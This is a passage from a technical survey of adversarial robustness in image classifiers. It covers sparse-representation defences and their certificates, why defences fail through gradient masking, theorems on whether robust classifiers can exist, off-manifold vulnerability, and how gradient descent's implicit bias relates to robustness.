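The 61.04% comes from a version of PGD that keeps updating its estimate of which coefficients the front end will retain. A version that ignored the front end when computing gradients left the accuracy at 64.62%. The same group's 2018 workshop paper, *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, had reported 84.04% for a four-layer network at a larger limit of 0.25, using a weaker attack. The stronger attack lowered the figure by 23 percentage points, even with a smaller limit. The verified MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested stays above 93% at a limit of 0.3.

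Gradients were still useful for attacking the network through the front end. An ℓ2 attack with no fixed limit on perturbation size fooled the defended network on more than 99% of the images, although about 94% of its perturbations exceeded 0.2 on some pixel. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also checked how many of the retained coefficients stayed the same under attack. The distribution was almost the same for images where the defence failed and images where it worked, so the condition behind the proof doesn't explain which images were safe.

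### Sparse principal components

Wavelets are fixed in advance, but a classifier can also use patterns learned from data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training images vary most and describes each image by its coordinates along them. Each direction usually mixes all the pixels, but sparse PCA requires most of the entries in each direction to be zero. Unlike the wavelet front end, sparse PCA uses the same patterns for every image.

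Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compared the two methods in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. They begin with a linear "head", a linear classifier that takes these coordinates as its input. If the rows of W are the directions and u is the vector of the head's weights, the score is u·(Wx) + b. The whole system is therefore a linear classifier with weights Wᵀu, and its exact tolerance is the margin divided by ‖Wᵀu‖_1 for ℓ∞ attacks and by ‖Wᵀu‖_2 for ℓ2 attacks.

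Sparse directions can reduce the ℓ1 norm considerably. A direction of length 1 that is spread evenly over 784 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 28. If it is spread evenly over 39 pixels, about 5% of them, the norm is 6.2. For a given u, a head that used only that direction would lose 4.5 times less margin to an ℓ∞ attack. But heads normally combine many directions. With 200 directions of 39 pixels each, the average pixel appears in about ten of them, so Wᵀu can easily have no zeros.

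Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity also reduces the ℓ2 (spectral) norm of W, but this doesn't follow from their setup. In both ordinary and sparse PCA, every row of W has length 1, and a matrix's spectral norm is at least the length of its longest row. In ordinary PCA the rows are also perpendicular, so the spectral norm is exactly 1. Sparse PCA can match that norm but can't go below it.

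For a nonlinear head, they multiply the head's Lipschitz constant by the norm of W. The product is only an upper bound on how fast the scores change. Training produces a different head for each projection, so the bound can't rank the two systems unless the heads' constants are also known. They also acknowledge that a smaller norm increases the certified radius only if the margin stays the same.

The experiments used a head with two hidden layers on 100 to 200 directions. In the sparse version, about 5% of the entries in each direction were non-zero. On MNIST, under a one-step ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA but fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At size 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and near chance with ordinary PCA. The advantage of sparse PCA was larger under PGD. Results were similar, though with lower accuracies, for distinguishing aeroplanes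 from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

Sparse PCA also did better under ℓ2 attacks, most clearly on the aeroplanes and frogs. The norm argument doesn't explain this. The largest ℓ2 limit tested was 0.20, compared with the usual 0.5 on CIFAR-10. With Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the advantage was only slight. Gradient masking in the sparse system could explain the smaller advantage, but so could Square Attack being weaker against both systems.

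### Sparse coding and the gap condition

In the wavelet front end, a coefficient that narrowly misses the top K drops straight to zero. Sparse coding chooses the coefficients in a way that avoids such jumps. It uses a dictionary D of patterns d_1, d_2 and so on, each of length 1, and describes the image x by the coefficients α that minimise

½‖x − Dα‖_2² + λ‖α‖_1.

This is the Lasso, with the image as the target and the patterns as the features. A larger λ produces more zeros. In supervised sparse coding, a linear classifier takes α as input, and training adjusts the dictionary and the classifier together. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) derived a robustness certificate for such classifiers in *Adversarial robustness of supervised sparse coding*. The certificate depends on the encoder gap, which measures how far the zero coefficients are from becoming non-zero.

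The code leaves out part of the image, r = x − Dα. At the minimum, |d_i·r| is at most λ for every pattern d_i, and a pattern's coefficient can be non-zero only if |d_i·r| equals λ. The gap of a zero coefficient is λ − |d_i·r|, and the encoder gap for s coefficients is the s-th largest of these gaps.

The remainder r is the point closest to x in the convex set of vectors u with |d_i·u| ≤ λ for all i. Adding a perturbation δ to the image x moves r by at most ‖δ‖_2, because moving a point can't move its closest point in a convex set any farther. Each d_i·r therefore also changes by at most ‖δ‖_2, so every coefficient with a gap larger than ‖δ‖_2 must stay at zero. If all the zero coefficients have gaps this large, the perturbation can't activate a new pattern, though it might still switch off an old one.

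Suppose the dictionary patterns are perpendicular, λ is 0.3, and the products d_i·x are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.05. The code is then (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0), and the two zero coefficients have gaps of 0.2 and 0.25. No perturbation shorter than 0.2 can activate either of them. Raising λ to 0.5 widens the gaps to 0.4 and 0.45 but also shrinks the active coefficients to 0.7 and 0.4. If a classifier adds up the coefficients, its score would fall from 1.5 to 1.1, so widening the gaps can reduce the margin.

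The gap is especially useful when the dictionary has more patterns than the image has pixels. Some combinations of coefficients then cancel out completely, and a tiny change in the image could in principle require a large change in the code. Small sets of patterns can still behave well. Suppose that for any coefficient vector v on the patterns that may be active, ‖Dv‖_2² is at least (1 − η)‖v‖_2², for some η below 1. This is half of what is known as the restricted isometry property. Since Dα also moves by at most ‖δ‖_2, the code α moves by at most ‖δ‖_2/√(1 − η). A classifier with weights w and margin m therefore keeps its prediction as long as

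‖δ‖_2 < min{ gap, m√(1 − η)/‖w‖_2 }.

The gap keeps the code on a set of patterns where the isometry holds, and the other term keeps the score from changing too much. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker finds δ or on the distribution of the images.

### Deleting neurons that stay off

A ReLU neuron that outputs zero is much like a zero coefficient. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) generalises the sparse-coding certificate to neural networks. The method identifies neurons that no perturbation below a certain size can switch on, deletes them, and calculates a Lipschitz constant for the remaining network.

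Let Φ(x) be the values of the last hidden layer. The map Φ is sparse local Lipschitz at x if there is a set I of neurons, a radius r and a constant l such that, for every x′ within distance r of x,

- every neuron in I outputs zero at both x and x′, and
- ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖_2 ≤ l‖x′ − x‖_2.

If the matrix A turns Φ(x) into scores, the prediction can't change under an ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

min{ r, margin/(2‖A‖_2·l) }.

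(The 2 is slightly cautious, because √2 is enough for ℓ2 perturbations.)

Finding r is easy for a single layer. A neuron that computes ReLU(w·x + b) and is currently off can't switch on until the input moves at least |w·x + b|/‖w‖_2. While it stays off, its row in the weight matrix and the corresponding column of the next matrix have no effect on the output. Deleting rows and columns can't increase a matrix's spectral norm and often reduces it.

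Consider a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons,

- h_1 = ReLU(x_1),
- h_2 = ReLU(10x_2 − 5),
- h_3 = ReLU(x_2 − 0.01),

and let the score difference between its two classes be g = h_1 − h_2 − h_3 − 0.2. At the input (1, 0), only h_1 is on and the margin is 0.8. To switch on h_2, an attacker has to move the input by 5/10 = 0.5. To switch on h_3, a move of 0.01 is enough. Since g is already a score difference, the certificate needs no factor of 2.

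| Neurons deleted | Lipschitz bound for the rest | Distance over which the deleted neurons stay off | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | No limit | 0.046 |
| h_2 | 1.41 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| h_2 and h_3 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The large weight on h_2 accounts for most of the global bound but has no effect near this input. Deleting h_2 increases the certified radius about elevenfold, to 0.5, which is close to the true distance to the decision boundary, 0.53. Deleting h_3 as well lowers the constant slightly more, but the guarantee then ends as soon as h_3 might switch on.

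The last row also shows why certificates confined to one linear region are weak, since some neuron in a large network is usually close to switching. Muthukumar and Sulam's reduced network is still nonlinear because its remaining neurons can switch freely.

In a deeper network, earlier layers may have magnified the perturbation reaching a later layer, so the later layer's switching distances must be divided by the Lipschitz bound of the reduced layers before it. The number of ways to choose how many neurons to delete in each layer grows exponentially with depth. Muthukumar and Sulam avoid trying them all by picking a candidate radius, deleting every neuron that provably can't switch within it, and checking whether the margin is large enough. A binary search then finds the largest radius that passes. They prove that no other choice of how many to delete in each layer would certify a larger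 radius.

They tested the method on fully connected networks trained on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In one MNIST network, at most half the neurons in each layer were active on any test image. They report that the reduced Lipschitz constant is typically two to three times smaller than the global one. This gain is useful but modest compared with the roughly 80-fold gap that Tsuzuku and colleagues found between certified and attack distances.

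Muthukumar and Sulam also compared the sparse method with two older certification methods on networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. After ordinary training, RecurJac, one of the older methods, certified the most. When training also encouraged the rows of each weight matrix to be nearly perpendicular, the sparse method certified the most on MNIST and was among the best on SVHN. It was also considerably faster. The same paper uses sparse local Lipschitzness to bound robust error on unseen data.

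Training methods that limit Lipschitz constants often keep the spectral norm of every full weight matrix close to 1. Muthukumar and Sulam point out that this is stricter than necessary, because only the reduced matrices need small norms. In the example, h_2 could have a weight of 1,000 and an offset of −500, and the certified radius would still be 0.5.

### Training networks to have sparse activations

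Guo and colleagues tested whether making activations sparser also makes a network more robust. They trained two small MNIST networks, LeNet-300-100, which has hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and LeNet-5, which is convolutional. In training they added an ℓ1 penalty on the neurons' outputs, as the Lasso does on weights. They measured sparsity as the share of neurons feeding the last layer that output zero. They measured robustness in the same two ways as for their linear classifiers, with a limit of 0.1 for the one-step ℓ∞ attack. They estimated ℓ2 distances with DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary.

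| Network | Neurons at zero | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Average ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45% | 98.20% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| | 76% | 98.27% | **39.9%** | **1.59** |
| | 95% | 97.96% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51% | 99.11% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| | 97.5% | 99.19% | **77.3%** | **3.17** |
| | 99.6% | 99.10% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

For both networks, a moderate penalty improved both measures, and a stronger one made them worse than with no penalty. The best level of sparsity differed greatly between the two networks. The decline was hard to detect from ordinary accuracy. In the sparsest LeNet-300-100, where only about five of the last 100 neurons were active, accuracy was only 0.24 percentage points lower than without the penalty.

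The table is weaker evidence of a real gain in robustness than it appears to be. The one-step attack is no longer exact for these networks, and both attacks rely on gradients, so a rise in measured accuracy could come from gradient masking. The penalty also shrinks the outputs of neurons that remain active, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the zeros.

Guo and colleagues' theory doesn't settle the question either. They bound the local Lipschitz constant by a product that includes, for each layer, the norm of a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. That norm is 1 if any neuron in the layer is active, so going from 45% to 95% zeros doesn't change these factors. They fall only if a whole layer is inactive, and then the scores no longer depend on the input. Muthukumar and Sulam get a smaller bound by deleting the inactive neurons from the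 weight matrices before taking the norms.

Networks often develop sparse activations without any sparsity penalty. *Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng et al., 2023) offers an explanation based on flat minima, solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. It relates flatness to robustness against perturbations of the weights and hidden features, and argues that sparsity is a step towards this robustness. If this is right, training favours sparse activations because they protect against disturbances inside the network. This doesn't imply that a sparse network will resist changes to its input.

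### Sparse defences that did not hold up

Some defences enforce sparse activations directly. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. When two neurons are nearly tied for the last place, a tiny change in the input can change which one is kept, so the output jumps. Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps because they make gradients unreliable for an attacker.

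Jumps also rule out the guarantees described above. A function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the winner-take-all rule does not ensure a gap between the weakest unit it keeps and the strongest unit it drops. The wavelet front end has the same problem whenever the smallest coefficient it keeps is too small to meet its condition.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, including k-winners-take-all, and circumvented each one with attacks designed for it. Athalye and colleagues had already broken stochastic activation pruning. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that many defences based on preprocessing the image, among which they count JPEG compression and PCA, also owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking.

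Sparse defences are especially prone to this problem because the step that creates the zeros often blocks or distorts gradients. An attack that works on an ordinary network may therefore fail on a sparse one that is no more robust. A measured gain is convincing only if the attack was designed for the sparse step. Even then, a later attack may reduce the gain, as when the front end's 84% fell to 61%. The gap condition and the sparse local Lipschitz certificate don't have this weakness, since neither depends on how an attacker searches.

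## Does low-dimensional data make robust classification possible?

The wavelet front end and sparse coding both exploit the fact that a few coefficients are enough to represent a natural image. Images also vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimates an intrinsic dimension of about 15 for MNIST, which has 784 input coordinates, and about 32 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Such structure can make a robust classifier possible, but low dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Ordinary training can leave a network fragile in the directions in which the data never vary.

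### Data for which no classifier is robust

For some kinds of data, every classifier has adversarial examples. Proofs of this rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space.

On a globe of radius 1, 55% of the surface lies in the northern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it. On a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, at most one point in seven million lies more than 0.1 from a given hemisphere. That distance is short compared with the typical distance between two random points on this sphere, which is about 1.57.

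Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use this fact to limit all classifiers at once. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to some class. The points it assigns to other classes then cover at least half. Such a set could have any shape, but an isoperimetric inequality guarantees that its neighbourhood is at least as large as a hemisphere's. If the density of the class is nowhere more than V times the uniform density, a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within distance ε of an adversarial example, with probability at least

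1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where n is the number of dimensions.

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube instead of a sphere. For ℓ2 perturbations, the corresponding probability is at least 1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this corrected form of the bound. For pure random noise, U is 1, and a perturbation of length 2 is enough for all but about one image in 3.6 million, whereas two such images with 3,072 coordinates are typically about 23 apart. The cube bound gives little information about ℓ∞ perturbations, and Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets come close to matching it, so a better proof could not improve it much.

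All of this assumes that the classes are spread out. Suppose two classes fill opposite caps of the 3,072-dimensional sphere, and each cap stops 0.1 short of the equator. Each cap covers less than one seven-millionth of the surface, even though it nearly reaches the equator. V is therefore more than seven million, and the bound at ε = 0.1 is vacuous. A classifier that divides the sphere at the equator resists every perturbation shorter than 0.1.

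Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, makes a different assumption about spread, a transportation-cost inequality. Gaussian classes, for example, satisfy it, and σ measures their natural noise. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction e of a class, attacks become effective once their ℓ2 length passes σ√(2 log(1/e)). With 1% error, the threshold is about 3σ, and a perturbation of length 5σ cuts accuracy on the class to at most 15%. For comparison, a typical member of a Gaussian class in 3,072 dimensions is about 55σ from the centre. The theorem also covers attacks that stay on a curved surface containing the data.

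This argument requires the classifier to make some errors, since otherwise the attacker has no error to move towards. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a study of data on two concentric spheres, concludes from a similar result that such theorems don't make defence impossible, but that a successful defence would have to generalise better.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) models low-dimensional data as images that a smooth generator produces from d independent Gaussian numbers. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L and no predicted class covers more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images have an adversarial example within distance 2L that the generator could also have produced.

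The number of pixels doesn't appear in this result, but d matters a great deal. If L is 1 and we scale the images to a typical length of about √d, the perturbation is 2% of an image's length when d is 10,000 and 40% when d is 25. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional.

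### How spread out are real images?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume that image classes occupy by fitting a box around each class, aligned with its principal components. They wrote the volume as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 resolution and 2.91 at 96 × 96.

The cube bound is informative about these classes only if πγ is roughly as large as λ, where γ is the mean squared change per coordinate. Typical attacks have a γ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, which makes πγ thousands of times too small. There weren't enough original photographs to measure the volumes, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues added flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies until each class had at least 30,000 images. That makes the exact values of λ uncertain, but probably not by enough to make the bound informative.

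The impossibility theorems are therefore correct, but these versions don't show whether any classifier can avoid adversarial examples on natural images.

### What a robust classifier requires

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability on a set of very small volume. They place the inputs in a unit ball, far enough from its edge that no attack can leave it. Suppose a classifier errs on at most a share δ of inputs when an attacker can move each one by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. Then at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its probability on a set whose volume is at most e^(−nε) times that of the region the classifier assigns to that class, where n is the dimension of the inputs. If there are K equally common classes, the same holds for every class, with Kδ in place of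 δ.

The small set contains the points at least ε inside the class's region. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, removing an outer layer of thickness ε from a region removes at least as large a share of its volume as it would from a ball of equal volume. A unit ball in 3,072 dimensions keeps only about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume after losing a layer 0.1 thick. For a classifier to be robust, most of the data must therefore lie in a tiny part of its class's region.

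Small volume is not enough, because two classes could concentrate on the same small set. Pal and colleagues add a separation condition:

- each class k has a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and
- at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the sets belonging to other classes.

A classifier then exists with an error of at most δ + γ under every ℓ2 perturbation of size ε. It predicts class k everywhere within ε of S_k, except where these neighbourhoods overlap. The distance in the condition is 2ε because an attack can move a point by ε and the neighbouring class's region can extend ε beyond its set. The construction uses only the separation of the sets, not their volume.

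Low dimension is a different property from either of these. The two caps on the sphere have tiny volume and are well separated, but they vary in every direction along the sphere. Two classes can also lie in the same plane and overlap completely. Any set within a lower-dimensional subspace has zero volume and so always passes the volume test. Whether a robust classifier exists for such data then depends on how far apart the classes are. Even if they are far apart, the theorem doesn't give a practical way to find the classifier.

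### A classifier built from subspaces

For one kind of low-dimensional data, Pal and colleagues do construct a practical classifier. They assume that each class lies near its own linear subspace and that the training images lie exactly on these subspaces. To classify an image x, they use the training images s_1, s_2 and so on as a dictionary and choose the coefficients c that minimise

‖c‖_1 + (λ/2)‖x − Σ c_i s_i‖_2².

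This is the Lasso again, with λ now multiplying the error, so the solution uses only a few training images. The classifier takes a vote among their labels.

The robustness proof uses the same geometry as the sparse-coding certificate. Solving the problem amounts to finding the point closest to λx in the polytope of vectors d with |s_i·d| ≤ 1 for every i. The face containing this point determines which training images contribute to the prediction. As long as a perturbation leaves the closest point on the same face, the prediction can't change.

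For example, suppose the two training images are (1, 0) from class A and (0, 1) from class B, and λ is 4. The polytope is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). For the input (0.8, 0.1), λx is (3.2, 0.4), and its closest point in the square is (1, 0.4). Only the image from class A votes. The vote stays the same as long as the first coordinate of the input is above 0.25 and the second is between −0.25 and 0.25. The largest ball around the input that fits in this region has a radius of 0.15, but an attacker can reduce the first coordinate by 0.5, or increase it by any amount, without changing the vote.

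Linear subspaces all pass through the origin, so the classes are never completely separated. In another two-class example from the paper, the classes are thin slabs around two perpendicular subspaces, and the error under an attack of size ε is guaranteed to be at most 2ε plus a small constant. An attack of size 0.05 could therefore cause errors on up to about 10% of inputs.

On MNIST, Pal and colleagues compared their subspace classifier with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction. With images scaled to length 1, smoothing's certified accuracy fell below chance at an ℓ2 radius of about 0.06. PGD attacks of size 0.4 also brought the smoothed classifier's actual accuracy below chance, even when confined to the regions that the subspace classifier certifies. This comparison favours the subspace classifier, which by construction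 can't change its prediction in those regions. In other directions, smoothing certifies perturbations that the subspace classifier doesn't. Also, real photographs may lie on curved surfaces instead of flat subspaces.

### Directions the data never use

The set that data lie on is often called the data manifold. An on-manifold perturbation moves an input along this set, for instance by making a handwritten 3 look more like an 8. An off-manifold perturbation moves an input away from the set, in a direction along which real data never vary.

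Classifiers can in principle avoid off-manifold weakness. Fawzi and colleagues consider a classifier that first replaces its input with the nearest image the generator can produce. Suppose an attack of length r on a generated image changes this classifier's prediction. The original image is r away from the attacked one, so the generated image nearest to the attacked one is at most r away from it. By the triangle inequality, this nearest image is at most 2r from the original. The classifier labels the two differently, so the nearest image is an on-manifold adversarial example. An unrestricted attack on this classifier must therefore be at least half as long as the shortest on-manifold attack.

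Standard networks behave very differently. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and altered it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions, whereas real images of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, the number of directions fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust network.

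Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks can't become robust unless this dimension falls. Their evidence is a correlation, which the sampling method partly produces. Random noise varies in every direction, so if a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples are still mostly noise and will have a high measured dimension.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples also exist for convolutional ReLU networks with random weights, at any constant depth. Training changes the weights, but possibly not all of them.

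*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows how some of the randomness in a network's starting weights remains after training. Suppose one pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image. The gradient for a first-layer weight on that pixel is proportional to the pixel's value, so it is always zero, and the weight keeps its random starting value. This has no effect on real images, but if an attacker brightens the pixel, the random weight can change the network's output.

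The same thing happens when the training inputs lie in any subspace. Each gradient update to a neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of those inputs, so it also lies in the subspace, and the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace never changes.

Melamed and colleagues study a network with m hidden neurons and n inputs, training only the first layer. The starting weights have variance 1/n, and the data leave ℓ directions unused. At an input that activates k of the neurons, the slope of the score in the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

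√(kℓ/(2mn)).

With 784 input dimensions, data in a 32-dimensional subspace and half the neurons active, this is about 0.49. If that slope continued, a score of 2 would fall to zero within a distance of about 4, while an input with coordinates of size 1 has a length of 28. The difference widens as the input dimension n increases, because the input's length grows as √n and the smallest training margin grows much more slowly.

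A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, since neurons can switch on or off as the input moves away from that point. Melamed and colleagues prove that an adversarial example exists when there are more unused directions. The attack sums the leftover random parts of the weight vectors, with signs chosen to push against the current prediction. In high dimensions these random parts are nearly perpendicular, so they barely interfere with one another. Apart from its sign and length, the perturbation is the same for every input, much like the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

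The proof requires ℓ, the number of unused directions, to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²n). Even a network with ten hidden neurons and 784 inputs would need more than 3,000 unused directions, which is impossible because its input space has only 784 dimensions. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the proof technique.

### Shrinking the leftover weights

The mechanism suggests two remedies. One is to start with smaller weights. If their initial standard deviation is β, the slope in the unused directions is at most β√(2kℓ/m) with high probability. Reducing β from the usual 1/√n to 1/(n√2) lowers the slope to at most 1/√n. By this estimate, an off-manifold attack would have to be about as long as the input.

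The other remedy is an ℓ2 penalty on the weights. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each training step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, and no gradient from the data restores them. For 784 inputs, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the penalty needs about 74,000 steps to shrink these weights as much as the smaller starting weights do.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to 32 principal components. Off-manifold and unrestricted attacks then needed larger perturbations to succeed. Attacks within the 32-dimensional subspace were almost unaffected, as one would expect, because training had already set the weights there. The theorems cover flat subspaces, and the question remains open for curved manifolds.

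### The gap between input and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song argue that weights left over from random initialization can't be the whole explanation. If a two-layer ReLU network trains long enough with the logistic loss, its weights keep growing, and their direction approaches a combination of the training inputs. For data lying exactly in a subspace, the leftover part becomes negligible by comparison.

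In their own data model, one source of off-manifold weakness remains even after complete training. The data form several clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. Each cluster varies in d intrinsic directions and has its own fixed random offset in the full input space. The network can use the offsets to recognise the clusters, so it gives them weight, even though they carry none of the underlying signal.

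Let g be the gap between the number of input coordinates and the data manifold's dimension d. Haldar and colleagues prove that a fully trained network classifies typical new points correctly but also has off-manifold adversarial examples. As g increases, their bound on the ℓ2 length of these perturbations falls and then levels off. Their bound on the ℓ∞ size goes to zero, because spreading the same ℓ2 length over more coordinates changes each one less.

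They tested the idea by putting grey borders around MNIST images, which adds pixels without changing the distances between images. With wider borders, a convolutional network's ℓ2 robustness declined and then levelled off, as the theorem suggests. But the border is the same in every image, so it contains no cluster offsets, and the experiment doesn't test the mechanism in the proof.

They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. Increasing the resolution from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 raised the number of input values from 12,288 to 307,200, but the estimated intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. All the networks had about 99% ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD was lower at higher resolutions.

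Higher resolution does not necessarily make robust classification harder. Shafahi and colleagues enlarge MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies. A classifier for the enlarged images can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the originals. Averaging divides the ℓ2 norm of any perturbation by at least b, so the best achievable ℓ2 robustness grows by a factor of b, as does the ℓ2 norm of the image. Adversarially trained networks followed this pattern at 28 × 28, 56 × 56 and 112 × 112, but ordinary networks became more fragile as the images grew.

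The content of the images seems to affect robustness more than their size does. CIFAR-10 and the 56 × 56 version of MNIST have nearly the same number of coordinates, but Shafahi and colleagues found CIFAR-10 networks far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

On real photographs, adversarial training doesn't always achieve the extra robustness that higher resolution could allow. For the vegetable seeds, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the mean squared change needed to fool an adversarially trained network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation therefore grew by only about 13%, whereas the block argument would allow it to grow 6.25-fold. The comparison is only approximate because real high-resolution photographs contain extra detail.

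### Slow learning in low-variance directions

Reducing images to their principal components often doesn't make networks robust, which suggests that unused dimensions aren't the only problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. It extends "on-manifold" to mean any direction with high variance and "off-manifold" to mean any direction with low variance, even one that carries useful information.

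Their example is telling birds from insects by wing length and the presence of a beak. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The beak distinguishes those cases, but it is a low-variance feature. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the high-variance direction, so it progresses slowly in the low-variance direction. If the standard deviations differ by a factor of 10, the low-variance weights need on the order of 100 times as many steps.

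The training loss can be close to zero even when the decision boundary passes very close to the data because the network has barely learned to use the beak. This can happen if the classes overlap only slightly in the high-variance directions, since those directions are enough to reduce the loss quickly. If the classes don't overlap in those directions, the slow direction isn't needed. The proofs cover logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, with data spread evenly over boxes.

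Haldar and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on unaltered images for far longer than usual. On MNIST, 1,000 epochs with an optimiser that adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss gave about 80% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs with an ordinary optimiser gave about 60% under attacks of size 8/255. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, did not improve.

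The CIFAR-10 figure was measured against PGD alone. It is well above the AutoAttack accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which would be remarkable if it held up under stronger attacks. But the training loss was already near zero after about ten epochs, so further training may have raised the measured robustness through gradient masking. AutoAttack would be a much better test of whether the decision boundary had moved.

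## Does training find the simple solution, and is it the robust one?

The fragility that Melamed and colleagues found comes from weights that training never changes, but the weights it does change can also make a network fragile, even when the classes are far apart and a robust network of the same form exists. In the best-understood cases, the fragile network is also simpler than the robust one.

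### The margin that training enlarges

A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data. Faghri and colleagues showed that in linear classifiers, the implicit bias of gradient descent favours robustness to ℓ2 attacks. A similar theorem holds for two-layer ReLU networks, but it does not imply robustness.

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and offsets, and let N(x) be its score, whose sign is the prediction. Multiplying θ by 10 multiplies every score by 100, so the predictions depend only on the direction of θ. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, under the exponential and logistic losses. Suppose the training loss falls far enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. They proved that θ then grows without limit,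 and that its direction converges to a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i·N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but it may not even be a local minimum. The problem is to find the shortest θ that gives every example a margin of at least 1. This is equivalent to finding the largest margin at a fixed length of θ, which is why researchers describe the bias as margin maximisation in parameter space.

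A linear classifier with a short weight vector always has a gentle slope, but in a network, the slopes of many neurons with short weight vectors can add up to a steep one.

### A larger parameter margin with less robustness

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example of this conflict. Take 784 input coordinates and 784 training examples. Example i has the value 28 (the square root of 784) at coordinate i and zero elsewhere, and half of the examples are positive. Both of the following networks have one neuron per example, whose output counts towards that example's class:

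- in network A, neuron i computes ReLU(x_i/14 − 1);
- in network B, neuron i computes ReLU(x_i/28).

Both networks give every training example a margin of exactly 1. The squared weights and offsets add up to 1,572 in A and 785 in B, so B is the better solution to the maximum-margin problem.

Network A is far more robust. Near a training example only one of its neurons is active, and each of the others stays off until its own coordinate reaches 14. No perturbation shorter than 14 can change the prediction. In network B, the other 783 neurons are all on the verge of switching on. Raising the 392 coordinates of the opposite class by 1/14 each, a perturbation of length 1.41, lowers the score from 1 to 0.

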